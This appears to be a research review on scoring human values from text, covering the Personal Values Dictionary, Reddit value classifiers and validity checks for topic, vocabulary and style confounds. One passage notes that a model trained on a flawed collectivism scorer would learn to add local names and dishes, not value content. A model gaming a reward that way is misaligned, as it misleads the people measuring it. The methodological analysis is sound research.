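# Separating value content from topic, vocabulary and style when values are measured from text

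## What a value score measures, and how topic, vocabulary and style get into it

Measuring values from text means estimating what a text presents as worth pursuing or protecting. Psychologists do this to study people who will never fill in a questionnaire, social scientists to compare online communities, and AI researchers to check whether a language model's output fits the values of some person or culture. The result is a value score, a number or label for how strongly a text expresses a given value, such as tradition or achievement. A value scorer is whatever produces that score, such as a word list, a trained classifier or a language model with instructions.

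A text's value content is what it treats as worth pursuing or protecting. But a text also has a subject, mentions particular people and places, and sounds stiff or chatty, and any of these can change its value score. A model's stories about Lagos might score as close to Nigerian values because the characters have Yoruba names and eat jollof rice, regardless of what those characters care about. The question is how much of a value score comes from value content and how much from everything else.

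### The Schwartz values and the moral foundations

Much of this work takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review of cross-cultural research, found that his model of values was the most common, used in 34 articles. In his theory, a value is a goal that holds across situations and guides a person's life. The original version has ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range into nineteen narrower values and tests them with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries.

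| Value | What it aims at | Parts in the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
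| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture, family or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

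The values form a circle in which adjacent values share a motive and opposite values conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Two oppositions organise the circle: openness to change against conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Schwartz and colleagues treat the circle as a continuum, with somewhat arbitrary borders between values. A scorer that mistakes tradition for conformity therefore makes a smaller error than one that mistakes self-direction for conformity.

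Two further features of the theory make values hard to score from text. Schwartz (2022) stresses that a person's values form an order of priority, and that the trade-off among competing values guides action. How often someone mentions a value is therefore at best indirect evidence of its rank. Schwartz also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. Someone can act on benevolence all day and then write about the day without naming it.

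The main rival scheme is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists its five original foundations, each with an opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity (or sanctity) and degradation. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes a later questionnaire that has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The foundations cover only what people find right or wrong, so they leave out pleasure and personal success, which are separate values on Schwartz's circle.

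### Three kinds of value scorer

This section uses the sentence "I turned down the promotion so I could look after my father" as an example. Its scores below are invented, but real measures use the same formats.

A value dictionary lists words for each value, and a text's score for a value is the share of its words that are on that list. *Whose Values?* (2025), which measures values in social media posts, mentions a 2020 dictionary whose makers drew on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Suppose "promotion" is on the achievement list and "father" is on the benevolence list. If a twelve-word sentence contains both words and no others from either list, each value scores one in twelve, about 8 per cent, even when the narrator is describing giving up one value for the other.

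A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of political texts, uses models that give a separate yes/no answer for each of nineteen Schwartz values, without drawing on the circle. For the sentence about the father, such a model might return "yes" for benevolence–caring and "no" for the rest. It might also return "yes" for achievement if most of the training texts about promotions came from ambitious people. Other trained models return a number on a scale.

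A prompted language model gets definitions of the values and instructions for rating. The prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 6 on each of the nineteen values, where 1 means "not like this concept at all" and 6 means "very much like this concept". A good model might give the sentence a 6 for benevolence–caring and a 1 for achievement. The prompt also includes the rule "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." Under this rule, a reply that states support for benevolence should get no credit for it unless it also recommends helping somebody. The rule suggests that its writers had seen scores rise when a value was named, or at least feared they would. It covers only the names of values, and the prompt has no similar rule for a text's subject, place names or tone.

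### Why score free text at all

Researchers usually measure people's values from text because they can't give those people a questionnaire. They can't survey every member of a forum, for example, or an author who died long ago. A language model can answer any number of questionnaires, and a lot of research on the values of AI systems has used them. But the answers have turned out to be poor evidence of a model's values, for two reasons.

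Models' answers to survey questions depend on the layout of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions for which they also had human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human answers had a standard deviation between countries of 0.114. The layout changes often moved the models' answers further than that, so reversing a list could shift a model from one country's opinions towards another's. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers appeared to favour some nationalities. When the scale had a midpoint, its answer was "No preference" every time. These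 models are now old and newer ones may be steadier, but the experiments give no grounds for assuming so.

The other reason is that models can recognise what a questionnaire measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed models an item from a standard values or personality questionnaire with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the questionnaire. When the items were replaced with real queries and replies that human raters had linked to the same values and traits, the average F1 was 0.09. A model that recognises that an item is about kindness can give the kind answer, and probably will if it was trained to be agreeable.

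Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's questionnaire profile matches its behaviour. They measured behaviour by the probability that each of eight open models assigned to ready-made replies, and used those probabilities to rank the ten Schwartz values. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking from reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. Rewording the items to hide their purpose also made the answers less consistent. The target trait's share of the variation in answers fell from 0.49 to 0.24 on the personality questionnaire and from 0.53 to 0.43 on the values questionnaire, though the

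second drop could be chance. In the same material, a person's questionnaire answers did predict which replies that person would identify with.

Models' unreliable answers to questionnaires are a good argument for looking at what they write when nobody is asking about their values. But that writing has to be scored, and the scorer may be unreliable too. Song and colleagues used fixed replies because they considered labels on open-ended answers too prone to error. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, models rated job application letters written in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. A prompted value scorer does a similar task, so its scores may also depend on how it is prompted.

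### Four routes to a wrong score

A confound is a feature that varies with the value in the data and changes the score without being the value itself. For example, formal prose might raise the conformity score. If every group in a study writes equally formally, the scores are all too high, but the groups can still be compared. If one group writes party manifestos and the other writes forum posts, the comparison is unreliable because formality accounts for some of the difference in scores. Four confounds are common, and the invented sentence pairs below show how each could distort a score.

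Topic is what a text is about. "The article explains how Catholic dioceses get their bishops" and "The article explains how rowing clubs get their captains" are about different topics, but they express the same values, and hardly any of them. If religion appears mostly alongside traditional attitudes in a scorer's training data, the scorer will rate the sentence about bishops higher on tradition.

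Vocabulary can distort a value score even when the topic stays the same. "The power was out all night" and "The electricity was out all night" mean the same thing, but a word list for power values counts only the first.

Cultural markers are words strongly associated with one culture, such as the names of people, places, foods and festivals. The sentences "Priya left her parents' flat in Pune because she wanted to live alone" and "Emma left her parents' flat in Leeds because she wanted to live alone" both describe a woman acting on self-direction. A scorer with a stereotype of India may still find more conformity or tradition in Priya's sentence. This error distorts comparisons between cultures, which researchers often want to make.

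Register, the variety of language that suits a setting, can also affect a value score. "Kindly refrain from depositing refuse in the river" and "Please don't chuck rubbish in the river" make the same request. The official phrasing sounds like a rule, so a scorer may score it as conformity even though both sentences are about protecting nature.

The routes overlap (a festival is a cultural marker and can also be a topic), but distinguishing them is useful because they need different repairs, and a study that has dealt with one has not necessarily dealt with the others. Replacing "power" with a synonym fixes the problem with that word. Priya's sentence needs a new name and a new town, or a neutral token in place of each. The notice about the river needs a complete rewrite, and rewording the article about bishops will not change its topic.

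### Presence and stance

Other errors occur when the scorer identifies the right value but misses whether the text is for or against it. Consider "Children should obey their parents without asking why" and "Nobody should teach a child to obey without asking why." In the usual terms, conformity is present in both, but the stance is for it in the first and against it in the second. *Whose Values?* mentions classifiers for the discussion site Reddit that report presence and stance separately, which is worthwhile because posts against conformity are common there.

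Many scorers combine presence and stance in one score. A "yes" for conformity could fit either sentence about children, unless the people who labelled the training texts counted only approval. On the 1-to-6 scale in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, the low ratings are ambiguous. The prompt counts a value as reflected when the text supports it, so a low rating can mean that the text opposes the value or doesn't address it. Averaging makes the problem worse. On a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for), a forum evenly split over obedience averages zero, and so does a forum that never discusses it.

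Each moral foundation has a virtue and a vice, and people can use words for the vice to defend the virtue. For example, "It was cruel to leave the dog in the car" uses the language of harm to insist on care. A measure that treats vice words as opposition to the foundation would score this sentence wrongly.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Researchers can measure values only indirectly, as they do intelligence and social class. Social scientists call such things constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to computer science, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied it to language models that judge text. Two parts of the framework matter most here.

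Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other trusted measures of the same construct. For a value scorer, these might be the judgements of careful readers or the writers' own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. The other measures need to be trusted because two measures can agree by sharing a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, would probably agree with other tools that also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that this agreement would hide their shared flaw. Two language models could likewise agree on value scores because they learned the same stereotypes from the same web pages.

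Discriminant validity requires that measurements of one construct correlate with those of another only as far as the two constructs are related, according to Jacobs and Wallach. Their clearest example of failure is American healthcare software that chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their future care. Black patients had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to treatment, so the software's measure of need partly measured access. Black patients made up only 18 per cent of those chosen. Similarly, a value scorer should not give a text a higher tradition score merely because the text is long, formal or set in Jaipur.

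Neither property is enough alone. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains this with tests of mathematics for AI models. Two such tests ought to agree with each other. But if each agrees just as well with a geography quiz, there is no evidence that they measure anything specifically mathematical. The Schwartz circle allows a similar check, since stances towards opposite values should tend to run in opposite directions. If a scorer finds that texts in favour of conformity are also in favour of self-direction, it is probably responding to something the texts share, such as earnestness. (The same check would be unfair to a scorer of mere presence. People often mention two values together because they conflict.)

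In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn the discriminant requirement into a two-step test. The researcher first tries to predict the score from nuisance features alone, namely topic, length, style and source. If the prediction is good, the score may measure little more than those features. The researcher then obtains an independent judgement of the construct, usually from human coders, and checks whether adding the score to the nuisance features improves the prediction of that judgement. Few researchers do this. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts from text. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measure was stable, one gave solid evidence of convergent validity, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity.

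### An invented example with four stories

Suppose a scorer rates short stories from 0 to 100 for collectivism, the priority of the group's claims over the individual's. Someone writes two plots. In the collectivist one a daughter gives up a job abroad to keep the family shop open, and in the individualist one she takes the job. Each plot comes in two versions, one full of local names, dishes and turns of phrase, the other plain. The scores are made up:

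| | Local wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivist plot | 80 | 60 |
| Individualist plot | 65 | 45 |

Changing the plot moves the score by 15 points in either column, and changing the wording moves it by 20 points in either row. So

score = 45 + 15 × (collectivist plot) + 20 × (local wording),

where each bracket is 1 if the story has the feature and 0 if it does not. The daughter who leaves, told with local colour, scores 65 and beats the daughter who stays, told plainly, at 60. Anyone using this scorer to make a model more collectivist would find that local names and dishes pay better than a change in what the characters choose. A model under training would find it too.

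This problem is hard to notice because the scores correlate at 0.6 with the plot across the four stories, and Li and colleagues cite 0.5 as the usual mark of a large effect. The discriminant check reveals it, since wording accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the scores and plot for 36 per cent. Real collections of text are rarely so well balanced, and a confound between wording and plot can make convergent validity look better than it is. If every collectivist story in the sample happened to be local and every individualist one plain, only the scores of 80 and 45 would remain. The scorer would then separate the plots perfectly, by 35 points, of which 20 would come from the wording.

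Li and colleagues propose rewriting each text to remove the value and keep everything else, scoring the rewrite, and subtracting that score from the original's. This works on this table, giving 15 for both the local stories (80 − 65) and the plain ones (60 − 45). But it requires a rewrite that changes nothing except the value, and a scorer whose errors are additive. A real scorer's errors may not be additive. For example, it might rate local wording as collectivist only when the story includes a family.

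### When the wording carries the value

The table also relies on the assumption that plot and wording are separate and that the value is entirely in the plot. Li and colleagues make the same assumption in their mathematics, where the construct and the nuisance features are disjoint sets of causes behind a text. For values this is often false. Schwartz and colleagues define tradition as preserving cultural, family or religious traditions, and one item in Schwartz's earlier survey of values is about being devout. A character who says "God willing" before every plan may be expressing this value, or may be using a habit of speech that is no more devout than "goodbye", which began as "God be with you". Which it is depends on the speaker and the place, so a scorer that always ignores the phrase will be wrong about some speakers, as will one that always counts it.

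Kinship terms raise the same problem. In much of South Asia a young man may call an older shopkeeper "uncle". If he said "sir" instead, he would still be courteous, but he would no longer suggest that the two owe each other something like family duties. Many researchers treat respect and duty towards elders as a value in its own right. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 13 articles that measured filial piety. So some of the 20 points for local wording in the invented table might reflect real value content. Perhaps 5 of them come from kinship terms that do place the family first, and 15 from the jollof rice. Neither the four scores nor thousands more from the same scorer could show how to divide the 20 points, because that requires readers who know what the words mean to the people who use them.

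Li and colleagues demonstrate their method by scoring short comments for gratitude. Topic features explained 78 per cent of the variation in the score, against 2 per cent for length and style, and they took this as a sign that the score can largely be recovered from these nuisance features. But they built the topic features from word frequencies, and the comments that scored highest were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks". The nuisance features alone also predicted the human labels for gratitude well, ranking a grateful comment above an ungrateful one about 97 per cent of the time. It seems odd to call the word "thanks" a confound here, because expressing gratitude in a comment is mostly a matter of saying it. Still, the word can appear without gratitude, as in one comment the score got wrong, which begins "Yeah thank you you ungrateful".

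## Counting value words: the Personal Values Dictionary

Counting words measures values only if people mention what matters to them. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues explicitly make this assumption in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020). They treat writing as a behaviour and assume that writers refer more often to the values they care about more. Their dictionary lists 1,068 English words, each under one of the ten Schwartz values. They expect someone who cares about security to use both "safe" and "dangerous" more often, so words for a value and words for its opposite both count towards it. The dictionary is therefore designed to measure whether a text refers to a value, regardless of the writer's stance on it.

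Earlier word lists were shorter or had other purposes. In 2008 the psychologists Bardi, Calogero and Mullen published a list with three words for each of ten values, such as "power", "strength" and "control" for the value of power. A list of thirty words misses most references to values. Other researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a general-purpose program with categories such as family and religion. In a study of 799 Reddit users that Ponizovskiy and colleagues review, no LIWC category correlated above 0.18 with a self-reported value. Others had a program extract themes from the texts themselves. These themes fit the texts they come from well, but they differ between collections, so results are hard to compare.

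### Choosing the words

Ponizovskiy and colleagues took candidate words from an existing list of 3,749 value words and their synonyms, from Schwartz's questionnaires, and from the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each word to a value, and the team dropped words that the experts found irrelevant or could not agree on. Each of the remaining 2,570 words belongs to only one value, because a word shared by two values would raise both scores at once.

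The team then checked which words on each list tend to occur in the same texts, using half of each of four collections: American fiction, personal blogs, political blogs, and essays in which people described their values and their past week. They kept a word if it clustered with others on its list in at least two collections and the cluster made sense as part of the value. The final lists range from 85 words for security to 140 for self-direction. The team validated them on the other halves of the collections and on Facebook updates by 141,408 people.

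Words can pass this filter because texts share a topic, even if their writers don't share a value. Words for worship, for example, would pass if some blogs were about religion and others weren't, whatever the bloggers believed.

### From a text to ten scores

This invented sentence has 25 words: "The landlord says that the lead pipes are no danger and no threat, but I avoid the tap and keep thinking about a different flat." Six of them are in the dictionary, and the calculation below assumes that the other nineteen are not. A value's raw score is its share of all the words in the text. Its relative score is the raw score minus the average over the ten values, which is 2.4 per cent here.

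| Value | Words counted | Raw score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | danger, threat | 8% | +5.6 |
| Power | lead | 4% | +1.6 |
| Conformity | avoid | 4% | +1.6 |
| Self-direction | thinking | 4% | +1.6 |
| Stimulation | different | 4% | +1.6 |
| Each of the other five | none | 0% | −2.4 |

Relative scores suit Schwartz's theory, in which a value matters by its rank among the others. (Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe subtracting the frequency of all value words. The table subtracts the average, as researchers do with Schwartz's questionnaires. The order of the values is the same.)

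Security scores highest, which seems right for someone afraid of the tap water. But the two words behind that score come from the landlord's reassurances, and a tenant who believed them and drank the water could use the same words. The power score comes from the name of a metal. In practice, nobody would score a single sentence, and some of these errors cancel out in a long text, but not if the author writes about plumbing professionally.

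### What the scores agree with

Internal consistency, which reaches 1 when the items of a measure all vary together, averaged 0.94 across the word lists, but a list of words about a single topic would also score high. Scores were less stable over time. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, relative scores from the two years correlated at 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition.

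To test Schwartz's circle of values, Ponizovskiy and colleagues drew maps that placed values close together if their scores rose and fell together. Schwartz's two oppositions appeared in every collection of texts they mapped. But in three of the five collections, self-enhancement lay closer to conservation than to openness, unlike in most surveys. The team judged the maps by eye and did not consider them conclusive.

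Comparisons with other word lists gave higher correlations, but the tradition score's correlation of 0.79 with LIWC's religion words is a concern. The score correlated at only 0.02 with a list of words about authority and respect, even though surveys find that people who value tradition also tend to care about authority. It looks much more like a measure of how much a text talks about religion than of how much its author values tradition.

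The most direct test is whether people who use more words for a value also rate it higher in a questionnaire. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had Schwartz questionnaires from the essay writers and some of the Facebook users. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, later applied the same 1,068-word dictionary to stories by psychology students in New Zealand. In the first study, 106 students described a positive experience and a great challenge. In the second, 152 described seven central memories. In the third, 150 made up stories about four ambiguous pictures, a technique psychologists use to bring out implicit motives, which people may not report. The table gives the correlation between word score and self-rating for each value.

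| Value | Essays | Facebook | Two experiences | Seven memories | Picture stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .23 | .11 | .00 | .11 | .02 |
| Stimulation | .12 | .11 | .00 | .25 | .02 |
| Hedonism | .22 | .10 | .06 | .09 | −.06 |
| Achievement | .17 | .10 | −.07 | .23 | .07 |
| Power | −.02 | −.04 | .13 | .13 | −.01 |
| Security | .00 | .02 | .05 | −.02 | −.03 |
| Conformity | .07 | −.05 | .15 | −.02 | −.03 |
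| Tradition | .31 | .16 | .16 | .08 | .04 |
| Benevolence | .18 | .07 | .09 | .14 | .15 |
| Universalism | .29 | .14 | .09 | .25 | −.07 |
| **Average** | **.16** | **.07** | **.07** | **.12** | **.01** |

The first two columns use relative scores and the other three use raw ones, so small differences between the studies mean little, but the general level is clear. Suppose someone picks two essay writers at random and guesses that the one with the higher word score also rates the value higher. At a correlation of 0.16, and with roughly bell-shaped scores, the guess is right about 55 times in 100, even though the writers had been asked to write about their values. On Facebook, it is right about 52 times in 100.

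Some scores track the wrong value. Facebook users who wrote more conformity words rated conformity no higher than others did, but they rated self-direction higher (0.17) and tradition lower (−0.17), nearly the reverse of what a conformity score should show. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that social pressure discourages people from expressing some values and encourages them to express others. Topic could also explain the result, if independent-minded people post more about rules and politics.

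The dictionary does slightly better at a person's whole ranking of values, but much of that success comes from matching the typical ranking. With the typical ranking removed, the match between words and self-reports averaged 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. For comparison, people who knew someone well reached 0.66 in an earlier study.

Group differences only partly matched expectations. Women used more benevolence words and fewer power words than men, as expected from surveys, but they unexpectedly used fewer universalism words. In American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, the Democrats used more universalism words and the Republicans more tradition words. The Republicans also used more self-direction words, although their supporters tend to value openness less. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that a party can use "freedom" to defend existing gun laws, in which case a self-direction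 word supports conservation values.

### Negation, double meanings and unavoidable words

Word counts ignore negation, but correcting for it surprisingly did not help. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted the essay scores for words such as "not", "very" and "but", the average correlation with self-reports fell from 0.16 to 0.14. This fits their assumption that a person who keeps writing that something is "not safe" probably does care about safety. But that assumption helps only researchers who want to know what is on the author's mind, not those who want to know what a text is for or against.

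Words with two senses can be counted towards the wrong value even in Schwartz's own questionnaire. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, ran the dictionary on its 57 items, whose intended values are known. Of 14 dictionary words in the security items, only 9 were on the security list. "Protect" counted towards universalism and "avoid" towards conformity. In the universalism items, "weak" counted towards power, presumably because the items were about protecting weak people. The counts did not reproduce the circle, but with so few words they were unlikely to.

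The dictionary did much better on text by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Fischer and colleagues asked the model to elaborate on each item five times, and for every value the matching word list scored highest. But a reply to a prompt about the importance of security has security as both its topic and its value, so a tool that detected only topic would pass this test.

Achievement word counts in the New Zealand stories seem to reflect topic more than students' values. Achievement ranked second in the word counts of students who described an experience and a challenge, but fifth in their self-ratings, and those who used more achievement words did not rate achievement higher. Describing a challenge requires words for effort and success. Achievement words also ranked second in the picture stories, where one picture showed a boxer and another showed women in a laboratory. Fischer and colleagues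 suggest that achievement may be on students' minds, which is possible, but the pictures seem a simpler explanation.

### Collectivism in American tweets

An expert's choice of words can also be wrong from the start. *Building Knowledge-Guided Lexica to Model Cultural Variation* (Havaldar, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) measured individualism and collectivism across the United States in 1.5 billion geolocated tweets by 6 million users. A cultural psychologist supplied 15 words for collectivism, including "duties", "loyal" and "community", and 17 for individualism. The researchers scored each state and compared the scores with an older survey-based ranking of the states and with three other indicators, such as religiosity.

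The expert's collectivism words failed to measure collectivism, correlating at −0.03 with the collectivism ranking and at −0.20 on average over all four comparisons. The individualism words worked, since a measure of individualism should correlate negatively with the same ranking and theirs was −0.51.

Havaldar and colleagues then added words with similar meanings and removed any word whose use across counties did not rise and fall with the rest of the list. This removed "community", one of the expert's own words, and "benefit", which can also mean a fundraising event. The new collectivism list correlated at 0.38 with the ranking and at 0.41 on average over the four comparisons. So word lists can track survey data across states, but 0.38 is probably too high, because the researchers tried several settings and kept those that agreed best with these same comparisons.

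They also applied the new lists to tweets that GPT-3.5 wrote in the role of residents of four states. New York correctly scored as very individualist, but largely because the model kept using local clichés like "the greatest city in the world" and "diversity of cultures", and "diversity" is on the individualism list. The results for the other three states were wrong.

### Translating a word list into Serbian

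Pavlović and Vesić Pavlović (2023), in *The development and preliminary validation of the Serbian value lexicon*, translated the thirty-word list of 2008, not the longer dictionary. They chose *brižnost* for "consideration", a conformity word, but *brižnost* is closer to "caring" and could as easily belong to benevolence. Serbian nouns also change form with their role in the sentence, and people write the language in two alphabets, but the searches covered only the basic form in Latin script.

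They first tested whether words for the same value appear on the same web pages. For each pair they divided the number of Google hits for both words together by the average number for each word alone. For *moć* (power) and *snaga* (strength), in thousands of hits, this gives

5,770 ÷ [(5,210 + 8,780) ÷ 2] = 0.82.

Pairs from the same value averaged 0.36 and pairs from different values 0.16, so the lists still worked to some extent after translation. The lists for stimulation (0.13 against 0.10) and conformity (0.15 against 0.12) barely worked.

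The second test's result, the most impressive of all, doesn't hold up. Pavlović and Vesić Pavlović counted the pages containing all three words for a value in each month from 2012 to 2022, and correlated the monthly counts of different values. They then compared these correlations with those from a Serbian survey and reported an agreement of 0.94 over 55 correlations. Ten values form only 45 pairs, so the other ten correlations must be those of each value with itself, which are perfect in both sets and inflate the agreement. Over the 45 pairs of different values in their published table, the agreement is about zero. For example, self-direction and security correlated at 0.88 online but at −0.30 in the survey. The English original reported 0.93 from the same procedure, so that figure needs checking too.

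The last test compared the websites of four organisations. Tradition words were the most common value words on the Serbian Orthodox Church's site, and power and security words were the most common on the army's. We would expect these results if the dictionary measured values, but also if it measured the topics that churches and armies write about.

### References to values and values held

Word counting has the advantage of being, as Fischer and colleagues put it, "straightforward, simple and transparent". The same text always gets the same score, which is not guaranteed with a prompted language model, and anyone can look up which words produced it. A researcher can quickly find that "lead" gave the tenant a power score and delete the word from the dictionary. Havaldar and colleagues could repair their collectivism list because they could see which words were in it.

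Another defence is that the dictionary was never meant to reproduce questionnaire answers. Ponizovskiy and colleagues recommend treating references to values as a separate indicator that complements self-reports. Fischer and colleagues add that questionnaires have their own biases, such as some people's tendency to agree with everything, so a low correlation may partly result from the questionnaire. These points are fair, but they only weaken the evidence against the dictionary, and a claim about what people value would still need other support, such as evidence from their behaviour. The best-known attempt to provide it used the thirty-word list of 2008 and found that achievement words in American newspapers rose and fell with the number of patents over the twentieth century. That correlation may not reflect values, because two series that both drift over a hundred years correlate easily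 and newspapers report on inventions.

The counts can show that one forum uses more security words than another. Concluding that its members care more about security requires assuming that people mention what they value, and for security the correlations between word counts and self-reports are all close to zero. The inference is safer for tradition and universalism, at least when people are writing about their own values.

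Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that even small correlations can give solid estimates of differences between groups if there is enough text. That is true of random error, but if one group posts about church and the other about football, more text will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Trained classifiers have the same problem. In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), scores from Reddit posts correlated with survey data at 0.55 across American states, but at −0.03 across countries.

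## Telling the subject of a post from its stance: Schwartz values on Reddit

Unlike the dictionary, a trained classifier can score presence and stance separately. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) recorded only presence on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2025) also recorded stance on Reddit in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. Recording stance should solve part of the topic problem, because a Catholic forum and an atheist forum both discuss religion but should differ in their stance on it.

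### What the classifiers learned from

Both teams trained their classifiers on the same two collections, neither of which is much like forum threads. For the first, *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gathered 21,374 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations, averaging about twelve words. They found the sentences by searching a larger collection for keywords linked to each value. Four crowdworkers then judged whether each situation promotes the value, hinders it or is unrelated to it, and Qiu and colleagues kept the sentences on which at least three agreed.

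Because the sentences were collected by keyword search, the data is biased toward the vocabulary in the keyword list. The sentences that workers judged unrelated came from the same search, which reduces the harm because a classifier can learn from them that a keyword isn't enough. But the data contains no examples of a value expressed without a keyword.

The other collection, ValueArg, consists of arguments. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had crowdworkers label 5,270 of them for 54 values. The workers imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and judged whether each value might be the answer. The labels therefore record only whether a value is present. An American collection on 71 controversial topics supplied 5,020 of the arguments, so a classifier could do well by learning which values go with which topic. To guard against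 this, Kiesel and colleagues tested their classifier on topics absent from its training data. Its average F1 over 20 broad groups of values was 0.34, against 0.28 for assigning every group to every argument. The best result for a single value was 0.81, for having good health, which is close to being a topic itself.

Classifiers trained on one collection also did worse on the other. Van der Meer and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the arguments and got an F1 of 0.76 on other arguments but only 0.46 on the everyday situations, where answering "yes" every time would score 0.40. Training on the situations gave 0.57 on the arguments, below the 0.64 scored by the Personal Values Dictionary, which needs no training. Training on both collections raised F1 to 0.79 on a mixture of the two. They used that version on Reddit, where they acknowledge that its errors are unknown.

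### Value profiles without stance

van der Meer and colleagues wanted to know whether people disagree online because their values differ. They started from pairs of posts that other researchers had labelled as agreeing or disagreeing, in discussions of Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter and the two main American parties. They then collected 11.4 million comments by 19,000 of the people involved and counted how often each person's comments touched on each of the ten values. For this they merged ValueNet's "promotes" and "hinders" labels into one label for presence.

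If differing values cause disagreement, people who disagree should have less similar value profiles. The team ran 100 tests of this, combining five discussions, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions per person. Most favoured the hypothesis of no difference. Six gave a Bayes factor above 3, meaning the data were more than three times as likely if the difference existed than if it did not. Five of the six came from the Black Lives Matter discussions. With so many overlapping tests, some of the six could be due to chance.

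This is weak evidence against the idea that values matter in arguments, because profiles without stance can make opponents look alike. Two people who write every day about whether children should obey their parents would both have profiles full of conformity, even if one says they should and the other says they shouldn't. The most frequent value also varied with the discussion. It was security among people in the Brexit discussions and self-direction among those in the Black Lives Matter discussions. The two groups may have different priorities, or they may write about different things.

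The team also asked 26 people to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and say whether they agreed with 22 of the posts. When the team compared these questionnaire profiles with the estimated profiles of the posts' authors, most results changed from negative to inconclusive.

### Adding stance

Borenstein and colleagues applied two classifiers to nearly nine million posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. The first classifier gives every post a relevance score from 0 to 1 for each of the ten values. A post can be relevant to a value it opposes. For example, the team's instructions to human annotators gave "I never went to church" as a sentence that expresses tradition. Where relevance is above 0.5, the second classifier gives a stance score from −1 (against) to +1 (for). This classifier was trained only on ValueNet, because ValueArg has no labels for stance towards a value.

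A community's scores are averages:

relevance = sum of the relevance scores of all posts ÷ number of posts

stance = sum of the stance scores of posts with relevance above 0.5 ÷ number of such posts

Suppose a forum has four posts, with relevance scores for tradition of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The forum's relevance is the mean, 2.0 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the first two posts have stances of −1 and +0.5, the forum's stance is the mean of those two, −0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25, and the other two posts don't affect it. A forum where one post in a hundred concerns tradition can therefore have as strong a stance as a forum where every post does.

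### The communities with the highest relevance

The relevance scores do reflect value content to some extent. Forums for debating abortion and anarchism have some of the highest total scores across the ten values, and forums for growing crystals and identifying fish have some of the lowest. But the rankings for single values closely resemble lists of topics. The table gives examples from the 30 communities with the highest relevance for each of five values.

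| Value | Examples | Common subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | r/Catholicism, r/religion, r/AskBibleScholars, r/atheism | Religion |
| Security | r/ww3, r/CombatFootage, r/nuclearweapons | War |
| Conformity | r/legaladvice, r/modhelp, r/policebrutality | Rules and the people who enforce them |
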